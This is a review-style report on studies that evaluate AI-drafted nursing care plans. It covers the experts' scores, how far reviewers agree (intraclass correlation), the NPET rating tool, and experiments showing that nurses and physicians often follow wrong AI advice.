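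According to Gilart and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the experts most on the hip replacement, where the symptoms were clearest, and least on the coronary case, which needed the most interpretation and where its choices of outcome and intervention fitted the patient's context poorly. Their scores only partly support this, because GPT-4 got 7 of 12 points on the coronary case but only 6 on the transient ischemic attack. The nurses also found the coronary case hard, with a median score of 1 for the diagnosis against GPT-4's 3. It is still plausible that GPT-4 does worse when a case needs more interpretation, which is a good reason to check a draft more carefully when the case is ambiguous. The researchers also argue that nurses adapt their reasoning to the patient's priorities and surroundings in ways that AI can't yet match. That may be true, but a multiple-choice test gave the nurses little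 chance to show it.

### Fluency in the standard vocabularies

Other researchers have asked AI for a whole plan, which is closer to what a drafting tool does. *An example of leveraging AI for documentation* (Dos Santos, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes the plan ChatGPT wrote for one hypothetical older patient with lung cancer. The plan closely matched the researchers' reference plan in scope, and 11 of its 16 terms came from the standard nursing vocabularies.

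ChatGPT-4 did about as well with a plan for a pregnant woman who had preterm labor and gestational diabetes, where 16 of 24 terms were standard. About two-thirds of the terms were standard in both studies, but each figure comes from a single plan. Research in this area is thin. Of the 20 studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence technologies in pregnancy and childbirth care* (Cho and Ahn, 2026), only one used a language model for nursing documentation.

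A nonstandard term is often harmless. If a draft for Mr. Hernandez read "weigh every morning on the same scale", any nurse could follow it, though the matching NIC label is "Fluid monitoring". A correctly worded NANDA-I diagnosis is more dangerous if it describes a problem that the patient doesn't have.

The lung cancer plan also shows ChatGPT under favorable conditions, because the researchers had already refined their prompting method over ten rounds, according to Columbia University School of Nursing. A nurse who gives the same tool a hurried two-sentence prompt shouldn't expect a plan of the same quality.

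Giving a model the current list of nursing diagnoses along with the case seems to help. *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care* (Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues, 2026) used the case of a patient who had a moderate reaction while receiving infliximab, an immune-suppressing drug, through a drip. An expert panel had listed 19 nursing diagnoses for this patient. With internet search on, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, available in March 2025, produced four of them and a fifth from an outdated edition of the NANDA-I list, for which the researchers gave half credit. When they then pasted the current list into the conversation and turned off the search, Gemini produced eight correct diagnoses and no wrong ones.

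Eight is a clear improvement, but Gemini still missed 11 of the 19. The pasted list may not explain all of the improvement, because Gemini was answering the question for the second time in the same conversation. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, improved only a little with the same list. If the gain holds for other cases, it would favor tools with the current vocabulary built in over general chatbots, though the nurse would still have to look for missing diagnoses.

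### What the drafts left out

Researchers who ask AI for full plans repeatedly find omissions. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated nursing care plans*, Çakır, Konyar and Musaoğlu gave ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek ten scenarios from fundamental, medical, surgical, pediatric and psychiatric nursing. Experts rated the plans as moderate to high in quality, with DeepSeek slightly ahead on accuracy and completeness. But every plan was incomplete and required a college reading level, which would be a problem if a nurse wanted to go through it with the patient.

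The surgical plans were the best. Çakır and colleagues think this is because care around an operation follows set protocols, which a model can reproduce. If so, nurses will probably need to add more to a draft in fields where care is less standardized.

A Chinese study, *Can large language models facilitate the effective implementation of nursing processes* (2025), gives a more specific example of an omission. Researchers tested Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 and Moonshot AI, in versions from September and October 2024, on the case of a patient with a glioma, a type of brain tumor. The case drew on the records of discharged patients, so it wasn't purely invented, but nobody acted on the plans. Three neurosurgery nurses agreed on 11 reference diagnoses and then compared the models' answers with them.

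ERNIE Bot produced ten diagnoses, of which seven matched the reference exactly and three were similar. Moonshot also produced ten, with six exact matches, two similar ones and two errors. The errors were "Abnormal Urination" and "Knowledge Deficiency", for which the nurses found no evidence in the information they had supplied. The researchers count one omission for Moonshot, but its eight matches seem to leave three of the 11 reference diagnoses missing.

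Both models omitted epilepsy as a potential complication. Brain tumors can cause seizures, so a nurse who relied on either draft might have left out seizure precautions. Both drafts did prioritize acute pain and brain herniation, a life-threatening shift of brain tissue under pressure, and they explained each answer, but their interventions tended to be too general to act on.

These gaps appeared even though people had done much of the preparatory work. Nurses had assessed the patient by hand using a template designed for neurosurgery, and the team had developed the template and prompts over 12 rounds. A model working directly from an ordinary chart does not have this preparation.

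Vague goals may be another common weakness. In *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)*, Abudari, Abu-abbas and colleagues (2025) had eight AI tools write a plan for each of eight simulated patients, 64 plans in all. The tools, tested in Jordan in mid-2025, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft Copilot. Each received the same short instruction, which asked for measurable outcomes. Twenty-three nursing experts then rated the plans on 34 items, from 1 (very poor or absent) to 4 (excellent).

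The average score was 3.23, a little better than "good". Planning scored lowest, at 3.18, and the researchers suggest that the tools had some difficulty setting measurable, time-bound goals. But implementation, the highest-scoring part, was only 0.11 points ahead, and such a small gap is weak evidence that goals are a particular problem.

The larger concern is that a high average can hide an unsafe intervention. One of the 34 items rates whether the interventions are evidence-based and safe, and a plan that scored 1 on that item and 4 on all the others would still average 3.91. A draft for Mr. Hernandez could get a nearly perfect score even if it included an instruction to encourage three liters of fluid a day. Hospitals that use a scale like this to choose a tool should check the safety scores separately and probably reject any plan that fails on safety.

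Abudari and colleagues also write that paid tools consistently outperformed free ones. The paid version of PopAI averaged 3.44, while Copilot came last at 2.99. A few differences between pairs of tools were statistically significant, but the overall comparison of the eight wasn't, so the results are a poor basis for choosing a product. A hospital also can't use them to judge whether a tool improves on its present plans, because the experts didn't rate any plans written by nurses.

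### Older and newer models

The oldest of these tests are now mainly of historical interest. *Could artificial intelligence write mental health nursing care plans* (Woodnutt, 2023) advised against using AI for this purpose until policy, guidance and the quality of the output had improved. It warned that ChatGPT's answers looked reasonable on the surface, so errors might go unnoticed and harm patients. That warning is still sensible, and it could apply even more strongly to a better model, because a nurse who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking for one.

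The neurosurgery researchers noted that accuracy was fairly low in the early studies, including Woodnutt's, and much better in the study by Dos Santos and colleagues. They suggested that the difference came from more carefully structured prompts and from having people do the assessment. OpenAI was also updating ChatGPT over the same period, so the prompts may explain only part of it.

GPT-4, the model in the Cádiz study, was released in March 2023. *Evaluation of large language models for nursing support in maternal venous thromboembolism*, published in April 2026, covers five somewhat newer models. Its subject is narrower than care planning in general: nursing support for women with blood clots in the veins during or after pregnancy. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek did well on accuracy, reliability and safety, while Huatuo and Kimi were less reliable on high-risk topics such as treatment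 and prognosis. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good result for one model applies to another, even one from about the same time.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released much stronger models since then, so a nurse with a current tool may well see fewer omissions than these researchers did. Their figure of 11 missed diagnoses out of 19 is not a reliable estimate of today's error rate. The older results are more useful as a list of things to check: whether the draft has missed a complication, whether the evidence supports each diagnosis, and whether the interventions are specific enough to carry out.

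### From a written case to a patient

Some limits of these studies apply whichever model is tested. The person who writes a case decides which facts matter, so the model only has to connect them. On a ward, somebody has to collect those facts first. Outdated data are also unlikely to cause errors in a test where the researchers supply a single, consistent description.

An invented patient also can't object to the plan. A real Mr. Hernandez might refuse to sleep propped upright, or might care more about getting home for a family event than about the order of his diagnoses. Abudari and colleagues made their test harder by including details such as cultural needs and trouble keeping to treatment, but the model is given these details in the text, so no one has to ask about them. Grading plans for real patients can come closer to testing whether a plan fits the patient.

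The scores also don't measure how much harm a bad plan would do. In the neurosurgery study, a missing seizure risk counts as one omission, as would a missing diagnosis about the patient's knowledge. On a real ward, the missing seizure risk might cause no harm because experienced neurosurgery nurses would watch for seizures anyway, but it could cause serious harm if a nurse from another ward was covering the shift and relied on the plan. The test doesn't include the staff, the patient's other treatment or luck, all of which affect the outcome.

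Finally, the researchers graded the drafts as the AI wrote them, but nurses are supposed to correct a draft before using it. An incomplete draft does little damage if the nurse notices what is missing, but a fairly good one could do more if it stops the nurse from thinking of a problem they would otherwise have found. To measure this, researchers would have to give the same case to nurses with and without an AI draft and compare the finished plans. The Cádiz team had most of what they needed to do this, including 54 nurses, GPT-4's answers and an expert reference, but the nurses answered without seeing GPT-4's choices.

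## AI care plans for real patients, and how far expert reviewers agree

In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhao, Zhang and Liu (2026), researchers in Xi'an, China, had ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 write care plans from the records of 120 real patients, all women who had recently given birth. Three experts scored the 240 plans. The researchers also measured how closely the experts agreed, which helps show how much to rely on a single nurse's review.

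### The Xi'an cases and scores

The women gave birth at Xi'an People's Hospital between January and April 2026. Most of them, 105 in all, had a complication of pregnancy, an abnormal delivery or some other recorded risk. The researchers removed identifying details and summarized each record in a fixed format that included the woman's age, earlier pregnancies, course of labor, blood loss, wound condition and main risk factors.

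The researchers gave both models the same prompt in Chinese. They asked for nursing problems, goals, interventions, things to observe, health education and follow-up, and asked when staff should call a physician or refer the woman elsewhere. They kept each model's first answer unedited.

The three experts worked in obstetrics or midwifery, and each had more than 15 years' experience. They practiced on sample answers before scoring the plans independently, without being told which model had written each plan. They rated seven qualities from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median (the middle of the three ratings) as the plan's score.

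| Quality | ChatGPT 5.5, average | DeepSeek V3, average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical appropriateness | 4.66 | 3.61 |
| Individualization | 4.07 | 4.24 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.66 | 3.39 |
| Actionability | 4.16 | 3.65 |
| Safety | 5.00 | 3.61 |
| Triage (when to call a physician or refer) | 5.00 | 3.27 |
| Structure and clarity | 3.68 | 3.70 |

ChatGPT was well ahead on most of these, and its safety score averaged 5.00, the maximum. Each plan's score was the median of three experts' ratings, so at least two of the three must have given full marks to every one of its 120 plans. If the third expert had spotted a hazard and rated a plan 2 for safety, that plan would still have scored 5. The result is strong evidence that the experts generally thought ChatGPT's plans were safe, but much weaker evidence that none of the 120 contained anything dangerous.

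DeepSeek scored slightly higher on individualization, by a statistically significant 0.17 points. Individualization was also DeepSeek's best score, while triage was its worst. A plan can evidently refer to a woman's own delivery and wound and still be weak on when to call the doctor, such as for heavy bleeding, infection or a blood clot after a birth. Nurses may be inclined to trust a draft because they recognize their patient in it, which seems a mistake given these scores.

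Zhao and colleagues didn't classify the errors and omissions in the plans, so they can't say what DeepSeek's plans lacked. The experts may also have learned to recognize each model's style after reading dozens of plans, and begun to score the style. The two models' safety scores barely overlap, if at all, which would fit either a real difference in quality or scoring by style.

### How real the cases were

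These cases are closer to practice than invented ones, because nobody designed them to illustrate a point. But the researchers left out records with substantial gaps in the core information or contradictions they couldn't resolve. A ward nurse can't leave out such patients. Mr. Hernandez's chart, for example, might hold both last week's weight and today's. Drafts for patients like him most need checking, but a study with these rules would have excluded him if nobody could establish which weight was right.

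The experts also judged each plan against the summary rather than the woman herself. The core items on the researchers' list don't include her mood, how feeding is going or who will help her at home, all of which matter in the weeks after a birth. A high score for individualization therefore means only that the plan fitted the obstetric facts in the summary.

As in the study by Abudari and colleagues, the experts had no plans by nurses to compare with the AI's. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians did make such a comparison, between edited AI summaries of hospital stays and edited summaries by other physicians. They judged the AI summaries to be more complete but to contain more invented statements. AI care plans could involve a similar trade-off, which the Xi'an scores would not show.

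Nobody used the plans to care for patients, so the scores, like those for the invented cases, don't show how much harm a weak plan would have done.

### What the agreement figure measures

When three experts score 240 plans, the scores vary for two reasons: some plans are better than others, and the experts have different opinions about the same plan. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from the plans:

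intraclass correlation = differences between plans ÷ (differences between plans + disagreement between reviewers)

Both quantities are variances, a standard measure of spread. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes the same ratio as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. A ratio of 1 means that every reviewer gives a particular plan the same score, while a ratio close to 0 means that a score depends more on who gave it than on the plan.

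Koo and Li (2016) give a common rule of thumb in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*. They call reliability poor when the coefficient is below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, good from 0.75 to 0.9 and excellent above 0.9. They also point out that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability.

The physicians who compared hospital summaries gave exactly the same rating in only 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the question, but were within one point of each other in 63% to 88%. An intraclass correlation of 0.6 doesn't mean that reviewers agree 60% of the time, so a hospital that wants to know how often two nurses would reach the same verdict should count that directly.

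Some versions of the statistic don't count it as disagreement when one reviewer is consistently harsher than the others, as long as everyone ranks the plans in the same order. Zhao and colleagues used the stricter version, absolute agreement, which counts that difference. This suits a ward, where a lenient nurse reviewing alone has no stricter colleague to balance them.

### From three reviewers to one

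In the care-plan stage of the Xi'an study, reliability across the seven qualities ranged from 0.446 to 0.749 for one expert's ratings and from 0.708 to 0.899 for the mean of three experts' ratings. Both ranges come from the same ratings, and simple arithmetic converts one to the other.

Call one expert's reliability *r*, and set the total variation in that expert's scores at 1. Then *r* of it comes from the plans, and 1 − *r* from disagreement. Averaging three experts' scores leaves the differences between plans as they were. But one expert's generosity partly cancels another's severity, and, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of raters. With three of them, a third of the disagreement remains:

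reliability of three = *r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r* ÷ (1 + 2*r*)

For the lowest figure, 3 × 0.446 is 1.338 and 1 + 2 × 0.446 is 1.892, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.707. For the highest, 2.247 ÷ 2.498 gives 0.900. The published values are 0.708 and 0.899, and rounding accounts for the difference. The same calculation for two experts would raise 0.446 to 0.617, so the second expert adds about 0.17 and the third only another 0.09.

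Working backward, the formula also gives an approximate figure for one expert on each quality. The last column of this table is a separate estimate of how much of the variation in the plans' scores came from the gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek. It is based on the averages and spreads that Zhao and colleagues published.

| Quality | Mean of three experts | One expert | Variation due to the gap between models |
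|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical appropriateness | 0.815 | 0.60 | 54% |
| Individualization | 0.875 | 0.70 | 1% |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.880 | 0.71 | 63% |
| Actionability | 0.732 | 0.48 | 26% |
| Safety | 0.841 | 0.64 | 80% |
| Triage | 0.899 | 0.75 | 89% |
| Structure and clarity | 0.708 | 0.45 | Under 1% |

Koo and Li advise using the single-rater figure if one person will do the rating in practice. That is the position of a nurse reviewing a draft alone, so the one-expert column applies, and it shows poor to moderate agreement. On actionability (whether staff could carry out the plan as written), disagreement accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in one expert's scores. One nurse could therefore find a draft specific enough to act on, and a colleague could reasonably send it back.

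The experts' agreement is only a rough guide to how far nurses on a ward would agree. Ward nurses have had no practice session with the scoring criteria, and many have less than 15 years' experience, so they might agree less than these experts did. But they can see the patient, which could prevent some disagreements, such as when two experts judge a wound care plan differently because each imagines a different wound.

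### How a gap between two models raises agreement

Zhao and colleagues pooled both models' plans when they calculated agreement, which can make reviewers look more discerning than they are. Suppose three experts all think one model's plans are about 1.4 points safer than the other's, but can't tell which of a single model's plans are safer. If each expert's scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, one expert's reliability would be about 0.66 across the pooled plans but zero within either model's plans.

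In Xi'an, the gap in safety scores was 1.39 points and a single expert's reliability was about 0.64. This pooled figure doesn't show whether the experts could rank plans by the same model. ChatGPT's plans all had the same median safety score, so the experts had little to rank.

Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, show how much reliability can depend on the material being rated. The same two raters used one scale to score recordings of 311 medical consultations for how far the clinician and patient had shared the decision. Their reliability was 0.821 in one group of patients, 0.295 in another and 0.644 in a third. Bobak and colleagues warn that pooling groups makes an instrument look better, but that this improvement is meaningless if people will later use the instrument on a single,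 more uniform group.

The Xi'an study found a similar contrast. In an earlier stage, the same experts scored the two models' answers to 30 questions based on clinical guidelines. The models were much closer on safety, with DeepSeek slightly ahead, and the reliability of the three experts' mean rating was only 0.406, compared with 0.841 for the care plans. Zhao and colleagues explain this in much the same way, saying that the differences were larger in the later task and so easier to see.

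Pooling doesn't fully explain the agreement, though. The models scored almost the same on individualization, and the experts still agreed well, so they must have been distinguishing between individual plans. The triage figure deserves more caution than its high value suggests. A ward that uses only one drafting tool needs to know how well its nurses agree about that tool's drafts, and the Xi'an figures probably overstate that agreement for safety and triage.

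Expert agreement varies across other studies. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of Large Language Model–Generated Nursing Care*, two experts rated AI-written care plans with single-rater reliability of 0.762 for safety and 0.817 for completeness, higher than in Xi'an. Six reviewers agreed less in *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI*, where reliability ranged from 0.42 to 0.56 depending on the aspect rated, even though the twelve models they compared varied widely in quality.

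### Agreement is not error detection

None of these figures measures how often reviewers catch mistakes. Three nurses might read a draft for Mr. Hernandez that doesn't mention his risk of falling. If none of them notices the omission, they may all give the draft 5 for completeness and agree perfectly. If one notices and gives it 2, agreement falls, although the review has become more useful. Under the Xi'an scoring method, the draft's median score would be 5 in both cases.

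So a reliability of 0.64 doesn't mean that one nurse catches 64% of unsafe interventions, and the formula can't be used to predict how many more a second nurse would catch. Averaging reduces scatter between reviewers but doesn't reveal a problem they all overlook, perhaps because they trained in the same place or because the draft influenced them all in the same way. To measure detection, researchers have to know in advance what is wrong, as they do in experiments that deliberately give people bad AI advice.

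The figures support treating one competent nurse's approval as an informed opinion that another competent nurse might not share. A second opinion is worth having if the first nurse is unsure. If either nurse thinks an intervention is dangerous, they need to find out whether it is, rather than average their views as researchers do.

### The Nursing Process Evaluation Tool

Abudari and colleagues developed a list of criteria that a hospital could use to score drafts, the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET), and used it to rate 64 AI plans for simulated patients. Its 34 items follow the nursing process, with 11 on assessment, six on diagnosis, seven on planning and five each on implementation and evaluation. Reviewers rate, for example, whether the plan separates subjective from objective data, draws correct NANDA-I diagnoses from the assessment, and sets measurable goals with a time limit.

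The researchers first asked 23 nursing experts in Jordan how relevant each item was. They revised or removed any item that fewer than 78% of the experts considered quite or highly relevant, and after two rounds all 34 remaining items passed. The item on safe, evidence-based interventions had the most support in its section, at 97%. The same experts then used the tool to rate the AI plans in their own specialties, producing 368 sets of ratings. A statistical analysis showed that ratings for items within each section were mostly correlated, as the researchers had intended.

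This is reasonable evidence that the tool covers what nursing experts think a plan should contain. Abudari and colleagues leave to future research whether plans that score well lead to safer care.

Their figures for agreement between experts are harder to accept. They report average reliability of 0.85 to 0.94 for the five sections, and 0.49 to 0.75 for a single rater, which is close to the Xi'an range. But in every section the average figure is identical to Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items in a section move together. The two statistics can be the same calculation. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that alpha, calculated across raters, equals one form of the intraclass correlation. The identical results therefore suggest that the researchers ran both calculations across items, but measuring agreement between experts requires comparing the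 experts' ratings.

The assessment and diagnosis sections also suggest that the averages were taken over items rather than experts. Their single-rater figures are almost equal, 0.50 and 0.49, so averaging over the same experts should have produced almost equal results, but the reported averages are 0.92 and 0.85. The averaging formula gives those values for 11 and six ratings, which are the numbers of items in the two sections. The other three sections fit the same pattern. The overall figure of 0.85 doesn't match its alpha of 0.94, so it may measure agreement between the experts, but the paper has no single-rater figure for it. How far two nurses would agree when using the tool is still unknown.

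The NPET would be slow to use at the bedside. At ten seconds an item, it would take nearly six minutes per plan and about 28 minutes for five patients, not counting time to open the chart or speak to anyone. It would give the nurse a set of scores, but the nurse needs to know which line to change. The tool also can't detect that the information behind a plan is wrong. A draft could earn full marks for correctly deriving its diagnoses from Mr. Hernandez's old office weight.

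The NPET is better suited to audit, which Abudari and colleagues also suggest. A hospital could take a sample of drafts each month, have two or three nurses score every one, and look for items that repeatedly score low. If the drafts keep lacking time limits for their goals, the hospital can change the prompt or ask the vendor for a fix. Averaging the scores is appropriate here because the purpose is to judge the tool, and no patient is waiting for the result. The hospital would first have to measure how far its own reviewers agree, and try the NPET on real records, since the Jordanian experts used it only on simulated cases. It might also watch for alternatives. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing*, set out to develop a preliminary framework from a literature review and three meetings with eight experts, so the field hasn't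 yet settled on one standard. Whichever list the auditors use, they should have the patient's chart open beside the draft, and for some of the sample they should talk to the nurse who looked after the patient that day.

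## Experiments on how people respond when AI advice is wrong

Several research teams have deliberately shown people wrong AI advice and recorded who followed it. Participants included nursing students, nurses, physicians and members of the public. Most of the tasks were narrower than reviewing a care plan, often a single judgment about a single case, so the results apply only partly to care plans.

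### A misleading risk score

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* on June 18, 2025, according to the university's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025).

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant judged ten historical cases from intensive care. Participants saw the patient's vital signs, lab results and demographic details, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. Sometimes they worked without AI. At other times they saw the patient's percentage likelihood of needing emergency care, annotations that highlighted the relevant data, or both.

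*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its percentage prediction was most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the prediction was most misleading.

The percentages measure how much of the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and other patients was lost, so a loss can exceed 100% if the gap reverses. Suppose that without AI, participants rated their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of four points. A 100% loss would close that gap, and a 120% loss would reverse it, leaving them 0.8 points more concerned about the patients who were safe.

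These results are for the best and worst predictions, so they don't show the average effect of using the tool. A hospital might still benefit overall if the tool seldom misled anyone. More worryingly, misleading predictions made nurses misjudge some cases that they found easy on their own but the algorithm handled poorly. Because their weaknesses differed from the algorithm's, the nurses should have been able to catch its errors in these cases, but they lost that advantage once they had seen its answer.

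Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and the annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. Participants followed wrong predictions even when the highlighted data didn't support them. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. Further analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right, and the researchers don't attribute the result to laziness.

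AI-drafted care plans often give a reason for each action, as the Columbia drafts did. The Ohio State result suggests that a bad reason won't reliably alert nurses to a bad action. It isn't conclusive, because a nurse can check a written reason such as "lungs clear on admission", whereas a highlighted heart rate has to be interpreted. But a fluent reason could also make a wrong action more convincing.

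The participants were mostly undergraduates judging old cases on a screen. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how nurses like them would behave in general. None of the participants could look at the patient in person, which is a ward nurse's best protection against wrong advice.

### How much wrong advice gets through

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 working registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI system. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each one, participants learned whether the AI had been right, and gained or lost ten points.

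Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The rejections include 50 decisions that participants never recorded, all in the half of the study with a 45-second limit. Excluding those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale. They evidently had some sense of which advice was bad, but often not enough to reject it. The 50% figure is striking because the AI was wrong more than half the time and participants found this out as they went along. Nurses with a more reliable tool may be even less wary.

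There are also reasons to think nurses might do better with care plans. The cases called for medical diagnoses, which most registered nurses don't make, and participants couldn't examine anybody. The researchers, who describe the study as a pilot, recruited participants through a paid online panel and didn't verify their licenses.

In a study closer to correcting a draft, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician addressed all four.

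Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four AI drafts. One draft misspelled a drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians caught that error. The last two errors resemble omissions in a care plan, because everything in the reply could be sensible advice for a different patient.

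At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so some changed the wording and left the error in. Counting edits could therefore badly mislead a hospital about whether its nurses are checking their drafts.

Biro and colleagues didn't have other physicians write replies from scratch, so it isn't clear how many would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, shows why such a comparison matters. When physicians could see the AI's wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden from them, they still made a matching error in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Some cases mislead people and software in the same way.

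Other experiments have found a clearer effect of the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), members of the public classified images of tissue samples. On ten samples of one type, people advised by a biased AI made 2.21 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for people working alone. These studies suggest that wrong advice adds errors, but fewer than the share of wrong advice people accept would imply.

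### Experience and training

Less experienced staff seem easier to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on physicians and AI, describes an experiment in which the least experienced mammogram readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray interpretation, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall but by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups.

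In an experiment by Kücking and colleagues, 223 physicians and nurses judged whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture), a task that nurses do regularly. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, and wrong advice made decisions significantly less accurate, according to *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026). Someone who is right half the time would be right about 91% of the time if their odds rose tenfold. Staff with more work experience were more accurate.

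The Ohio State researchers write in AI Frontiers, however, that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians who had been taught AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. A ward that has its newest nurses check drafts alone is probably relying on the people most likely to miss an error, but assigning the job to senior staff wouldn't prevent every missed error.

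### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

An obvious remedy is for people to make up their own minds before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Members of the public read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. One group judged each case before seeing an AI assessment. The other group saw the assessment first and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgment.

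In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last. On that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The difference looks like strong support for having people judge a case before they see the AI's assessment.

But the first group then saw the AI's assessment too and had to confirm or change their own, and their accuracy fell to 43%. The AI-first group scored 34% at the same step. That difference was not statistically significant, so although judging first improved the initial judgment, it did not clearly improve the final decision.

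Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's answer. The options were a high, medium or low probability of guilt, so anyone who rejected the AI's answer without choosing the right one must have chosen "medium". They didn't believe the AI, but it made them less sure of what they had read. A nurse could respond to an AI draft the same way. If the nurse heard crackles in Mr. Hernandez's lungs and the draft says they are clear, the nurse might write "reduced breath sounds", which is neither what the nurse heard nor what the AI wrote.

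Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, using clearer evidence and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. In those three cases, participants rated defendants' guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence, those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18, compared with 28 among those who saw it first. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71, respectively. The final decisions were again about equally poor. After seeing the AI's assessments, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three cases right.

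Seeing a correct assessment first helped people in the first experiment but had no significant benefit in the second, larger one. People who judge first may therefore miss out on this benefit, though the larger experiment gives little reason to worry about that.

*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with health professionals that had opposite results. Physicians diagnosed more accurately when they decided before seeing the AI's advice. Veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice from the start, because those who had already decided rarely changed their minds. Deciding first protects people from bad advice, but it can also stop them from using good advice.

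Kim and colleagues' own experiment had 50 pharmacists check whether pills matched a prescription, and measured their trust in the AI rather than their accuracy. When the AI wrongly objected to a correct decision they had already made, their trust fell about two points further on a 100-point scale than when they saw the same kind of mistake from the start. Nurses could likewise start to ignore valid objections from a tool that often interrupts them with unfounded ones.

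The Spanish experiments apply only loosely to nursing. The participants had no training in the task, nothing at stake and no way to gather more evidence. When a nurse's assessment conflicts with a draft, the nurse can listen to the patient's lungs again, which is much better than splitting the difference. A care plan also has many parts, and a nurse who has already listed the patient's main problems can see at once if the draft is missing one. Neither experiment tested for omissions, where judging first could be most useful. As in the experiments, an independent judgment probably won't protect the plan if the nurse abandons that judgment as soon as the draft conflicts with it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle such conflicts, but on a busy ward that would be realistic only for the serious ones.

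### How accurate the AI has to be

If people follow a good deal of wrong advice, one response is to require more accurate AI. Tajima, a nursing researcher in Japan, built a simulation in August 2026 to estimate how accurate it would have to be. In the main version, a clinical error happens when the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Reliance is the share of recommendations that the nurse follows. It rises with the AI's accuracy and the complexity of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a nurse with no experience and a highly complex task, Tajima's coefficients give:

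reliance = 0.671 + 0.301 × AI accuracy

If the AI is right 70% of the time, reliance is about 0.88. Multiplying that by the 30% of recommendations that are wrong gives an error rate of about 26%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, reliance rises to 0.94 but the error rate falls to about 9%. Tajima ran 10,000 simulated decisions for each of 27 combinations of accuracy, experience and complexity, and used the equations to find the lowest accuracy that would meet a given target.

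| Nurse and task | AI accuracy needed for under 10% errors | AI accuracy needed for under 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, high complexity | 89% | 78% |
| No experience, low complexity | 85% | 67% |
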